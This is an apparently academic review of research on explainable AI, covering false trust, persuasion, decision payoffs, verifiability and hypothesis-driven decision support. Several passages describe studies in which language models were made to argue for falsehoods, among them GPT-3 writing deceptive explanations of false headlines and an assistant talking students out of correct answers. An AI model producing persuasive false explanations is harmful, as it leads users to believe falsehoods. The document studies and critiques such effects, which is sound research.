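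One-sided explanations could lower false trust even though people believed more wrong answers, because false trust is the share of wrong answers among all the answers people judge correct. Given 100 right and 100 wrong answers, people who saw only the answer would judge about 60 of the right ones and 54 of the wrong ones correct, so their false trust would be 54/114, or 47%. With one-sided explanations, the numbers would be 74 and 58, and false trust would be 58/132, or 44%. People would accept four more wrong answers but also 14 more right ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

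False trust also depends on how often the system is right. If it is right a share *a* of the time, and people judge a share *c* of its right answers and *w* of its wrong answers correct, then

false trust = (1 − *a*)*w* / [*ac* + (1 − *a*)*w*].

In the experiment, *a* was 0.5. If people read one-sided explanations from a system that was right 90% of the time, and judged right and wrong answers as they did here, their false trust would be only about 8%, but they would still believe 58% of its mistakes. The share of wrong answers that people believe is therefore a better measure for comparing explanations of different systems.

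By that measure, two-sided explanations did best, and Palod and colleagues conclude that only they genuinely helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But people judged just as accurately with the reasoning trace. The summary also led people to believe more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer alone did. Each percentage in the table's first two columns is based on about 100 judgments, so the seven-point gap between two-sided explanations and the answer alone could easily be chance. The results justify testing two-sided explanations further, but don't establish that they work.

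After each problem, participants also said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations and 56.5% of the reasoning traces. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided explanations after R1 had answered, so they could not have recorded how R1 reached its answer.

People who found a trace helpful judged the answer correct 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their judgments were accurate. Those who found it unhelpful judged the answer correct only 35.6% of the time, and 66.7% of their judgments were accurate. Finding a trace helpful was therefore much more closely associated with believing the answer than with judging it accurately. It may not have caused the belief, since people who had already decided that an answer was right may have rated the reasoning behind it more favourably.

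### Explanations of false claims

The wrong answers in that study were unintentional. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) deliberately used the language model GPT-3 to argue for falsehoods. They had it complete sentences such as "This is TRUE because..." for false headlines and "This is FALSE because..." for true ones. One false headline stated that Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza" on 2 April. GPT-3's explanation was that the organisation was launching a national bus tour with a stop in Raleigh.

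Nearly 1,200 Americans each rated 20 headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict on each and could then revise their ratings. Some saw only the verdicts, while others also saw explanations. About half of the verdicts were wrong. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and an explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict alone lowered belief by 1.72 points, and an explanation lowered it by another 0.72. In both cases, the explanation increased the effect of the wrong verdict by a little under half.

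Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They suggest this is because falsehoods are more novel and more emotional. But people who already lean towards the truth have less room to move towards it than away from it, which could produce the same result even if deceptive explanations were no more persuasive. They did not preregister this comparison.

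People who did well on a test of careful thinking were not significantly less affected. People who said they knew a lot about a headline's subject were slightly more likely to believe a deceptive explanation of a false one. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the explanation was a bad argument, meaning that its reasons, even if true, would not have shown that the headline was true. For true headlines that the AI called false, the effect of a bad argument was not statistically significant.

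These results depend on the researchers having correctly sorted true statements from false ones, and they got at least one wrong. Danry and colleagues list as true the trivia statement that the black box in a plane is black, with an "honest" explanation about matte black paint and a "deceptive" one saying that the box is bright orange. Flight recorders are bright orange, so participants who believed the "deceptive" explanation learned something true. The results for headlines do not include this item, but a similar mistake among the 28 headlines would be harder to spot. If the sorting was otherwise sound, the results show how persuasive an explanation can be without succeeding in the sense defended earlier, which requires the recipient to form a true belief.

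### Detail, tone and facts

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra et al., 2025) tested how the detail and tone of an AI's answer affect its persuasiveness. Detailed answers contained at least two citations, two facts and two statistics. The tone was hesitant ("I'm not sure"), neutral or emphatic ("undoubtedly"). The 304 participants judged factual claims and opinions on a scale from 0% to 100% before and after reading the AI's answer. They could not choose 50%, so they had to take a side.

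Researchers often record only whether a person changes sides. Wu and colleagues also measured

belief shift = *a* × (belief after − belief before),

where *a* is 1 if the AI supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it. Suppose the AI supports a claim, and one person goes from 30% to 70% while another goes from 60% to 90%. Their shifts are 40 and 30 points. A study that counted only changes of side would record the first and miss the second.

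Detailed answers in a neutral tone changed beliefs most. Emphatic answers also shifted beliefs but led fewer people to change sides. Participants changed sides to agree with the AI in 21.0% of cases and became more confident in a view they already shared with it in 28.7%. In 19.3% of cases they moved away from the AI's position, though some of them had misread the answer. The figure was 12.2% when measured against what participants thought the AI had said.

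On factual claims, the share of people on the right side rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. But the AI's factual answers were always correct, so the experiment cannot show whether detail helps people recognise a correct answer or merely makes any answer more convincing. The researchers also excluded ten people who got fewer than half of the factual claims right. Since agreeing with the AI guaranteed a right answer, the exclusion probably removed some of the people the AI had persuaded least.

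The strongest evidence that content matters comes from conversations about conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. A language model summarised the theory, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 immediately before and after a conversation in which the model tried to change their minds. The first study, with 1,290 people, varied one feature of the conversation at a time. The second, with 903 people, compared the conversation with a single message tailored to the person's theory and with a chat about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs.

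| Study | Condition | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First | Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| | AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| | Answers about half as long | 13.8 |
| | Participants told the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| | Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| | AI told not to use facts or arguments | 3.8 |
| Second | Standard conversation | 14.6 |
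| | Single message | 11.8 |
| | Unrelated conversation | 1.4 |

Only removing the facts made a clear difference. In that condition, the AI still told participants that their theory was false, but it relied on analogies, stories and emotional appeals, such as asking them to think of the victims of 9/11. It made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other conditions of the first study. When the researchers asked people whose belief had fallen what had persuaded them, most mentioned facts, evidence and logic, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness.

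The first study could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six or seven points, so rapport or a neutral manner may matter a little. The instruction to avoid facts also removed citations and reasoned argument, so it is impossible to tell which of these changed people's minds. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but the conversations still had a large effect on those with little trust in it.

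### Advice that is consistently wrong

People who cannot check a claim may judge it by how often its source has been right before. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people do this. Students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant based on GPT-4.5, which argued for the answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right for some students and always wrong for others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. The researchers recorded how often it persuaded students.

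The table omits a third group, whose assistant was right half the time, from the first two experiments. It includes students in the third experiment who saw only a one-line hint naming an answer. "Feedback" means the students learned the correct answer after each question.

| Experiment | Feedback | Persuaded by an assistant that had been right | Persuaded by an assistant that had been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
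| First: conversation | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Second: conversation | No | 90% | 89% |
| Third: conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Third: conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Third: one-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Third: one-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

Students who got feedback learned to discount an assistant that had misled them, but without feedback its record made no significant difference. Students in the second experiment said afterwards that an always-wrong assistant had made more mistakes than an always-right one, yet it persuaded them just as often. The experiments without feedback are closer to how people use these systems, because people usually ask an AI about things they don't know and may not learn for months, if ever, whether it was right.

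In the third experiment, the last question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. By then it had given four correct answers, each confirmed by feedback, and it persuaded 67% of the students to abandon their own correct answer. Its record gave them good reason to trust it, but a good record can also make people more vulnerable to an adviser's next mistake. Conversation persuaded 42% of students overall, while a bare hint persuaded 17%.

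On the last question of the first experiment, the assistant argued for the right answer with about half of the students and for a wrong answer with the rest. The students' average confidence rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% after it. The share who were right went from 51% to 47%, because the effects of the right and wrong arguments roughly cancelled out.

### Belief or agreement

Someone who moves a slider towards the AI's answer may believe it, or may only be accepting it for the task. Paying participants for accuracy helps to separate the two, so the judgments of the engineering problems are better evidence of belief than the choices of routes. But a participant who has no idea whether an answer is right may still bet on the AI without believing it.

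The conspiracy experiments give a better reason to rule out mere agreement. Participants who only wanted to please the AI could have done so just as easily when it used no facts, since it still told them they were wrong. But belief fell only about a third as much in that condition as in the standard conversation. Deference may explain part of that third, but it cannot easily explain the other two thirds of the effect. Telling participants in advance that the AI would try to persuade them also made no clear difference, although it might have put them on their guard.

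People who respond to facts may be responding only to what looks like evidence. Costello and colleagues did not test whether invented facts would have worked as well. The students' conversations offer some evidence, because the assistant argued for both truths and falsehoods. On the last question of the first experiment, where students were unsure, it persuaded them 76% of the time when it argued for the truth and 82% when it argued for a falsehood, a difference that could be chance. The first conversation was about a question on which the student was confident, and the assistant had no track record yet. In that conversation, across the first two experiments, it persuaded 84% of the students it disagreed with when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. Jones and colleagues suggest that people need some knowledge of a subject to detect falsehoods about it, which would make explanations most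 likely to mislead the people who depend on them most.

Students who received feedback came closest to real belief, but this belief was about the assistant rather than its answers. They applied what they had learned about its reliability to a new question and revised their view of it as the evidence changed. The experiment took a single session, so it did not test whether what they learned lasted.

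Of these studies, only the original 2024 experiments on conspiracy theories measured whether the effects lasted. Costello and colleagues report that belief was still lower two months after the conversation and had not changed substantially in that time. The 2026 experiments measured belief only immediately afterwards, as did the studies of headlines, engineering problems, and detail and tone. A person who believes a false headline just after reading an explanation may have forgotten the explanation by the next day, or may remember the claim but forget that it came from a machine.

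The conspiracy conversations also explained the world, not an AI system. Someone who reads in one that the flag on the Moon had a horizontal rod to hold it out learns a fact she can check elsewhere, but nothing about why the model produced it. The explanations of headlines and the one-sided and two-sided explanations of engineering problems were likewise arguments about whether an answer was right. Only the reasoning traces and their summaries could be read as describing how the system reached its answer. The lasting effect of the conspiracy conversations is therefore poor evidence that belief in a bank's explanation would last, because the bank's reasons for refusing applicants concern a model they cannot inspect.

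## Measuring explanations by the decisions they improve

People usually consult an AI system to help them make a decision. A doctor may use one to decide whether to order a biopsy, and she has little reason to care whether she could predict its next answer. Many researchers therefore judge an explanation by whether people make better decisions with it. This test can catch explanations that persuade people of wrong answers, because a doctor who believes a wrong answer will usually treat the patient badly. But if the system is right more often than she is, an explanation can also improve her decisions just by making her defer to it.

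### Prediction tasks and real decisions

Asking people to predict a system is easier than studying the decisions they make with it, and researchers have often assumed that an explanation that helps with one task will help with the other. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues tested this assumption with photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on each plate, and was right 75% of the time. It explained its answers with either photographs of four similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

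In the first experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content of each meal and predicted the AI's answer. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no help, 19 saw only the AI's recommendations, and 65 saw recommendations with each kind of explanation in turn.

| Task | Measure | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI | Accuracy | 64% | 64% |
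| | Share who trusted this version more | 58% | 42% |
| Deciding | Accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| | Share who trusted this version more | 35% | 65% |

People could predict the AI equally well with either explanation, but the similar plates were much better for catching its mistakes. For example, when the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, people could see that the plates in the explanation held different food. Yet people who had to make the decisions trusted the list of ingredients more.

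Buçinca and colleagues think the results differ because a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, while people making a decision can ignore it. They also had 11 people think aloud while making the same decisions. Eight of them preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the prediction task, perhaps because talking made them think harder about the explanations. Some designers try to produce this effect through what they call cognitive forcing. The study shows that researchers cannot assume prediction and decision tests will agree, although one task with a simulated AI cannot show how often they disagree.

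Explanations also raised the accuracy of people's decisions from 68% to 74%, though the AI alone would have scored 75%. The gain is less certain than it looks, because the statistical test apparently treated 2,016 answers as independent although they came from 84 people, only 19 of whom saw no explanations.

### When the AI is no better than the person

That last comparison applies to many early successes. In Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone judged 51% of reviews correctly, and the AI judged 87% correctly. People with the AI's help got about 75% right, so they would have done better to leave the decision to the AI. An explanation can produce this kind of improvement without helping anyone tell good advice from bad.

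Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a US law school admission test. The AI was right about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Participants earned money for each correct answer, and those who judged reviews earned a bonus for getting more than 90% right, which they could not do by copying the AI. The researchers wanted to see whether people and the AI together could do better than either alone, a result they call complementary performance.

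Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation. One version gave reasons for the AI's preferred answer, and another for its two most likely answers. A third, adaptive version added reasons for the second answer only when the AI was unsure. For reviews, the reasons were highlighted words or phrases. For the logic questions, the researchers wrote short arguments because no automatic method produced reasonable ones.

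On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw reasons for its preferred answer. People and AI were more accurate together than either was alone on all three tasks (beer reviews, book reviews and logic questions), but no type of explanation improved accuracy significantly over showing the AI's confidence. For beer reviews and logic questions, reasons for the preferred answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, they helped even when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could spot its mistakes on that task without help.

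Confidence is a hard baseline to beat, since people who see that an AI gives its answer a 60% chance of being right already have reason to be careful. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, finds it ironic that researchers often do not count such figures as explanations. If they did, the experiment would be evidence that a simple kind of explanation works.

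### What the meta-analyses found

People who claim that explanations do not improve decisions usually cite *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. An effect size here is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, and one experiment can supply several. Of the 370 effect sizes, 142 (38%) involved explanations. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) incorrectly describes this meta-analysis as covering 370 studies, about half of which provided explanations.

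People working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.62 standard deviations when they had explanations (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.73) and by 0.65 when they did not (0.52 to 0.78). With or without explanations, they did slightly worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work.

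However, these averages mostly compare different experiments, with different tasks, systems and participants. If researchers tend to add explanations when a task is hard, the averages could hide an effect of the explanations. The experiment by Bansal and colleagues is better evidence on this point, because chance alone determined who saw an explanation.

In a follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone had AI agents find and code experiments on generative AI, which yielded 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better on its own, the people or the AI. This time, however, the gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002). The researchers call this analysis exploratory because they tested many overlapping features of the experiments separately. The gain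 over people alone was also larger when the AI was better than the people, so explanations may have helped by making people defer to a stronger system. The result is a reason to reopen the question for generative AI, but it does not show that people understood anything better.

### How much an explanation could help

When an explanation fails to improve decisions, researchers often can't tell whether the explanation was bad or the task left nothing to gain. Guo, Ustun and Hullman propose calculating in advance how much anyone could gain. The researcher first specifies a decision task, which consists of:

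- the possible states of the world, such as whether a patient is ill;
- the available actions, such as whether to order a biopsy;
- a payoff *u*(*a*, *s*) for taking action *a* in state *s*;
- the prior probability of each state.

She also needs data on how the information people will see is related to the true state. She can then calculate how well an ideal decision-maker would do, one who knows all these probabilities, updates them by Bayes' rule and always takes the best action. With information *V*, the ideal decision-maker's average payoff is

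*R*(*V*) = average over *v* of [ the highest expected *u*(*a*, *s*) given *v* ],

where *v* is what the information turns out to be in a particular case. This is the rational benchmark, and nobody with the same information can beat it on average. The baseline *R*(∅) is the payoff from the best single action for someone who knows only the prior.

Suppose a biopsy pays 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not, and doing without one always pays 0.5. If 30% of patients are ill, a biopsy for everyone pays 0.3 on average and a biopsy for no one pays 0.5, so the baseline is 0.5. Now suppose that every patient has a scan, that 30% of the scans are positive, and that 80% of the patients with positive scans are ill. The ideal doctor orders a biopsy for these patients only. (Among the rest, 6 in 70 are ill, so a biopsy would pay only about 0.09.) Her average payoff is

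0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59,

and the scan is worth 0.59 − 0.50 = 0.09.

Guo and colleagues call this 0.09 the theoretic value of explanation, although they calculate it without using any explanation. It measures how much a doctor could gain by using the scan perfectly, and so how much room there is for an explanation to help. If only half of the patients with positive scans were ill, the average payoff for them would be 0.5 with or without a biopsy, and the scan would be worth nothing. An explanation might still improve the decisions of doctors who ordered far too many biopsies, but telling them that most patients are healthy would also do this.

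Real doctors already use some of the information in a scan. Suppose a doctor overlooks a third of the positive scans at random and orders biopsies for 20 patients in every hundred, 16 of whom are ill. Her average payoff is (16 + 80 × 0.5)/100 = 0.56. To measure the information she leaves unused, the researcher calculates the payoff the ideal decision-maker would get if it saw only her decisions. It could do no better than follow them, so the remaining 0.03 is the human-complementary value.

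Finally, an experiment measures the behavioural value, which is the change in people's actual payoff when they receive the explanation. If the doctor now orders biopsies for 25 of the 30 patients with positive scans, 20 of whom are ill, her payoff rises to 0.575.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | 0.59 − 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Human-complementary value | 0.59 − 0.56 | 0.03 |
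| Behavioural value | 0.575 − 0.56 | 0.015 |

A gain of 0.015 looks negligible by itself, but it is half of what this doctor could have gained.

Guo and his co-authors work through a similar example with hospital records and chest X-rays, and obtain a theoretic value of about 0.12. They had no real biopsy decisions, so they generated some by applying rules to radiologists' reports. The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, so the generated decisions contained almost no useful information. The example therefore illustrates the calculation but gives little evidence about what doctors overlook.

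### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

Suppose the system reads a scan, reports that it is positive and highlights a dark area. A program computed the highlighting from the scan and the system's output. Anyone who has both, and knows how such scans are related to disease, can learn nothing more about the patient from the highlighting. In symbols,

*R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*),

where *X* is the input, *Ŷ* the system's output and *Z* the explanation. Guo and colleagues prove this with a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, from which it follows that a signal computed from another cannot be more useful than the original for any decision. For the same reason, the system's output adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has every input the system used.

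People do benefit from signals of this kind. A summary adds no information to the document, but it helps a reader who has only ten minutes. The highlighting can help a doctor who would have overlooked the dark area. It can also help her judge the output by comparing what the system relied on with what she would have relied on herself. In both cases, the explanation makes up for a limit in the person's attention, time or reasoning. Two equally faithful explanations may make up for different limits, so we can't tell how useful an explanation is just by comparing it with the system. This argument, which comes from a theory about a reasoner who needs no explanations, strongly supports the user-centred view.

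The proof makes two assumptions that often fail in practice. The first is that the ideal reasoner knows how scans relate to disease in the whole population, whereas a doctor may learn about that relationship from an explanation made up of four past cases. The second is that the ideal reasoner has all the system's inputs. A refused loan applicant may not know what is in her credit file, so she can learn something new from a letter that mentions a missed payment, including that the file contains a mistake.

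### Scoring beliefs instead of actions

The framework can also measure the accuracy of beliefs. Researchers ask the doctor how likely it is that the patient is ill, rather than whether she would order a biopsy, and score her answer. They have to choose the scoring rule carefully, because some rules reward exaggeration. Suppose she thinks the chance is 80%, and her score is 1 minus the distance between her stated probability and the truth (1 if the patient is ill, 0 if not). An honest answer would earn her 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, while claiming to be certain that the patient is ill would earn her 0.8.

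Under a proper scoring rule, nobody can expect a higher score by stating a probability they do not believe. Guo and colleagues show how to derive one from any decision task: give a stated probability *p* the payoff of the action that would be best if *p* were correct,

*û*(*p*, *s*) = *u*(best action given *p*, *s*).

In the biopsy example, any probability above 0.5 earns what a biopsy would earn, and any probability below 0.5 earns 0.5. The doctor cannot gain by lying, but she also loses nothing by saying 55% when she believes 80%, since either answer leads to a biopsy. To detect such differences, researchers need a strictly proper rule, under which only the honest answer earns the highest expected score. A common one is

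score = 1 − (*p* − *s*)²,

where *s* is 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not. If the true chance is 80%, a doctor who says 80% scores 0.84 on average, one who says 100% scores 0.80, and one who says 55% scores 0.78.

Such differences matter when circumstances change. Suppose one doctor thinks patients with positive scans have an 80% chance of being ill and another thinks 55%. With the original payoffs they order the same biopsies, so a study of their decisions would find no difference. If the procedure becomes riskier, so that not doing it has a payoff of 0.7, the first doctor still orders biopsies for these patients and averages 0.73, while the second stops and averages 0.70. When the payoffs are uncertain, Guo and his co-authors therefore recommend comparing explanations over the whole range of thresholds at which a person might switch actions. This resembles the requirement that a real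 belief guide inferences in new cases, because a belief that is accurate enough for one decision may be too inaccurate for the next.

In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman recommends asking people for both a belief and a decision. If a doctor's probabilities are accurate but her decisions are poor, she got the information from the explanation but failed to apply it. If her probabilities are also inaccurate, she never got the information. Hullman also warns that researchers often give participants one scoring rule, or none, and then grade them by a different one. A doctor told to avoid missing any cancer will order many biopsies and look irrational to a researcher who counts only correct diagnoses.

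### Old experiments and a simulated auditor

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to data from two earlier experiments, Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews and Bansal and colleagues' review tasks. The table shows how much each explanation changed the share of correct decisions.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Heatmap of important words | +0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
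| | Similar reviews | +0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| | Heatmap of random words | +0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Book reviews | Four kinds | 0.00 to +0.01 | |
| Beer reviews | Four kinds | −0.02 to 0.00 | |

Random heatmaps produced most of the improvement that real ones did, and the intervals overlap. The randomly highlighted words contained no useful information about the review or the AI's reasons, so most of the improvement probably came from people more often following an AI that was much more accurate than they were. The placebic explanations similarly made people more compliant.

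The analysis gives a different reason for the small effects in the book and beer reviews. On their own, nearly all the explanations contained almost no information about the right answer that wasn't already in people's own decisions. Guo and his co-authors write that the framework would have predicted the failure, but they already knew the results. A fairer test would be to predict an experiment's results before running it.

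The benchmarks may also be too low. Every review is different, so an ideal decision-maker who had seen the data could recall the label of each text and score 100%. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues grouped similar texts and calculated the benchmark for the groups. But the participants had read the full texts and might have noticed details that the grouping removed. The researchers acknowledge in their appendix that the benchmark is therefore no longer guaranteed to be an upper limit on what people could achieve.

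They also applied the framework to an audit of a language model, in which the auditor had to decide whether the model's training data had included toxic comments. The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into patterns that people can try to name, such as one that responds to insults. Explanations with one pattern did not improve the auditor's accuracy, but explanations with five patterns improved it by 0.04.

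This audit used the language model Qwen3-14B as the auditor, with no human participants. The same model had also written the descriptions of the patterns. The instructions described the model as a security analyst only when they included explanations, so this difference in wording may account for some of the small improvement. Hong and Roth found that language models' predictions rarely matched people's, which is another reason not to count this result as evidence about human auditors.

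### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) offer a simpler account in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that explanations lead to complementary performance only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI says that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws the route, she can check it in seconds, and she has to solve the maze only when the route runs through a wall. She may then do better than either she or the AI would alone, even if the AI is often wrong.

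Most explanations do not make the AI's answer this easy to check. Highlighting the cheerful words in a film review shows what the AI relied on, but the reviewer may have gone on to say that the film was terrible, so a reader still has to read the whole review to check the answer. Even in the maze example, a good route proves that there is a way out, but a bad route does not prove that there is none. A route to one of three exits also would not show which exit is nearest.

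Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies. In 21 of them, people with explanations did not outperform both the AI alone and people alone. In three they did, but the AI's recommendation and confidence were enough to produce the same result. In the remaining five, which included mazes and trivia questions, people with explanations outperformed both. These five were the only tasks in which the explanations let people verify the AI's answer. However, Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed this, and knowing the results may have influenced them.

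Guo and colleagues reply that an explanation can help without revealing the right answer, because people combine it with other things they know. For example, a doctor might learn that the system often misses tumours behind the ribs. This would not verify any particular output, but she would know when to rely on her own reading of the scan. The theoretical point is correct, but the reanalysis is weak evidence against Fok and Weld, because the heatmaps that improved the detection of fake reviews still left people less accurate than the AI. Fok and Weld also treat verification as a matter of degree, so they could count a highlighted area as useful if it made a scan quicker to check. But the more broadly they define verification, the closer their claim comes to saying that explanations help when they help people find the right answer.

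A route drawn through a maze is a good explanation of an AI's answer even if the AI found that answer in a completely different way. Fok and Weld accept this and argue that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it lets someone check the answer. Checking the route gives a person a well-founded belief about the maze, but not about the AI. That is enough for someone who wants to get out, but an applicant refused by a bank needs to know what the bank's model did, and she has nothing like the maze to check its decision against.

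### Relying on a system for good reasons

Studies of reliance, meaning whether people act on a system's output, have a related problem. Researchers often call reliance appropriate when a person accepts correct advice and rejects incorrect advice. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance and think it is a poor standard. In the biopsy example, a doctor who treats every positive scan as a sign of disease will misdiagnose 6 of the 30 patients. By this standard, she over-relied on the scan in those six cases, although nothing she could see distinguished them from the other 24.

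They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which counts following the system as appropriate whenever a person should expect it to do better than she would. Someone who is right 60% of the time should accept advice from a system that is right 99.999% of the time, even on the rare occasion when the system is wrong. This standard is closer to asking whether her beliefs are justified, since it depends on what she had reason to expect. It also requires researchers to decide what information she should have used, such as the system's record, the details of the case or the explanation.

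Someone who relies on a system only because of its overall record can be justified, but she will never do better than the system unless she can recognise the cases in which it is likely to fail. Overall accuracy can hide whether she has learned to do this, so researchers should report people's accuracy separately for cases where the system was right and cases where it was wrong. Buçinca's participants reached similar overall accuracy with both explanations, and only the separate figures showed that one explanation was much better at exposing the system's mistakes.

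### Better decisions and better beliefs

Better decisions are therefore weak evidence that an explanation has improved what people believe about a system's reasons. The random heatmaps improved decisions without showing any reasons. At most, they strengthened the belief that the AI was worth following, which happened to be true. People's beliefs can also improve without changing their decisions, as when a doctor's estimate rises from 55% to 80% but the doctor would have ordered the biopsy anyway.

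The framework can test beliefs about an AI system if researchers define the state as a fact about how the system behaves. In most studies the state is a fact about the world, such as whether a patient is ill or a review is fake. For a refused loan applicant, the state could instead be whether the bank's model would approve her after another year in her job. She would choose between waiting and applying elsewhere, with payoffs that reflect what she would lose by waiting. Researchers could ask her for a probability as well as a decision, and rerun the model to score both. Both should improve with an accurate explanation and get worse with a persuasive but false one.

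Payoffs can leave out things that people care about. A reader of Hullman's blog imagined an AI counsellor that advises a woman against studying physics because she would probably regret it. If the explanation is that the department mistreats women, she might enrol out of indignation. The explanation has then made her decision worse as measured by the researchers' payoffs, although she may have understood it perfectly and acted on values that the payoffs ignore. Hullman agreed that a fuller theory should allow for researchers specifying the decision wrongly. Asking the student how likely she thinks she is to regret her choice would show that she had believed the explanation.

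None of these experiments tested whether people decided better after the explanations stopped. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues note that their estimates do not establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention. Experiments could easily add a test by withholding explanations for the last third of the cases while still giving the system's recommendations. People who had learned where the system tends to fail should keep catching its mistakes, while people who had only been checking each explanation as it appeared should start to miss them.

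## Explanations designed to support the recipient's own reasoning

Some researchers want explanations to help people reason about cases themselves, instead of justifying an answer the system has already given. A person who catches a system's mistakes only while an explanation is on the screen has not learned to do this. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-Driven Decision Support*, compares two friends with equally good judgement. Bluster always announces an answer, even when unsure, and then gives reasons for it. Prudence asks what you are planning to do and gives reasons for and against it. When Miller surveyed an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster. He thinks developers of explainable AI have mostly built systems that behave like Bluster.

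### Committing to a judgement first

The simplest remedy is to delay the answer. People who see a recommendation before they have thought about a case tend to give it too much weight, which psychologists call anchoring. Cognitive forcing is a name for designs that make people think before they can follow a system. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, list four:

- The person sees the recommendation only if she asks for it.
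- She records a decision, then sees the recommendation and may change her mind.
- She has to wait 30 seconds for the recommendation.
- She sees the explanation but never the recommendation.

A loan officer who has to record his decision before seeing the model's score will notice when the two conflict. Otherwise, he may never find out that he would have decided differently.

In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested the designs that delay the recommendation. Miller reports that people followed wrong recommendations slightly less often than with ordinary explanations, but overall performance did not improve significantly and people liked these designs least. Le and colleagues add that cognitive forcing can take more time and reduce trust. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, gives the accuracy of the AI in the study as 75%. Le and colleagues write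 that it was always right, but then nobody could have followed a wrong recommendation. The 75% figure would help explain the mixed result, since people who rely less on such an AI avoid some of its errors but also lose some of its correct answers.

Hiding the recommendation altogether may better support the recipient's reasoning. Kornowicz cites a 2022 experiment by Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina in which people who saw only explanations made better decisions and learned more. Their learning is relevant because real belief has to outlast the explanation, but they learned about the task rather than the AI.

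Miller likens cognitive forcing to Bluster, his example of an adviser who recommends an answer and justifies it, with a pause added. The explanation still covers only the answer the system recommends, so a person who favours a different answer gets no help examining it.

### Evidence for and against each answer

In Miller's alternative, evaluative AI, the person chooses which hypotheses to examine. The system provides evidence for and against each, normally without making a recommendation.

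His example is diagnosing a skin lesion from an image and a few facts about the patient. The tool can distinguish seven conditions. It sets aside the four unlikely ones and highlights melanoma, basal cell carcinoma (another skin cancer) and actinic keratosis (a rough patch caused by sun damage). The doctor suspects basal cell carcinoma and selects it. The tool then lists the evidence for it (the lesion is on the back, has a certain colour, shows scarring and sometimes bleeds) and against it (the lesion is asymmetric, itches and has recently changed colour). Asymmetry and changes in colour are well-known warning signs of melanoma, so a careful doctor would examine that hypothesis next. She then makes the diagnosis herself, using whatever else she knows about the patient.

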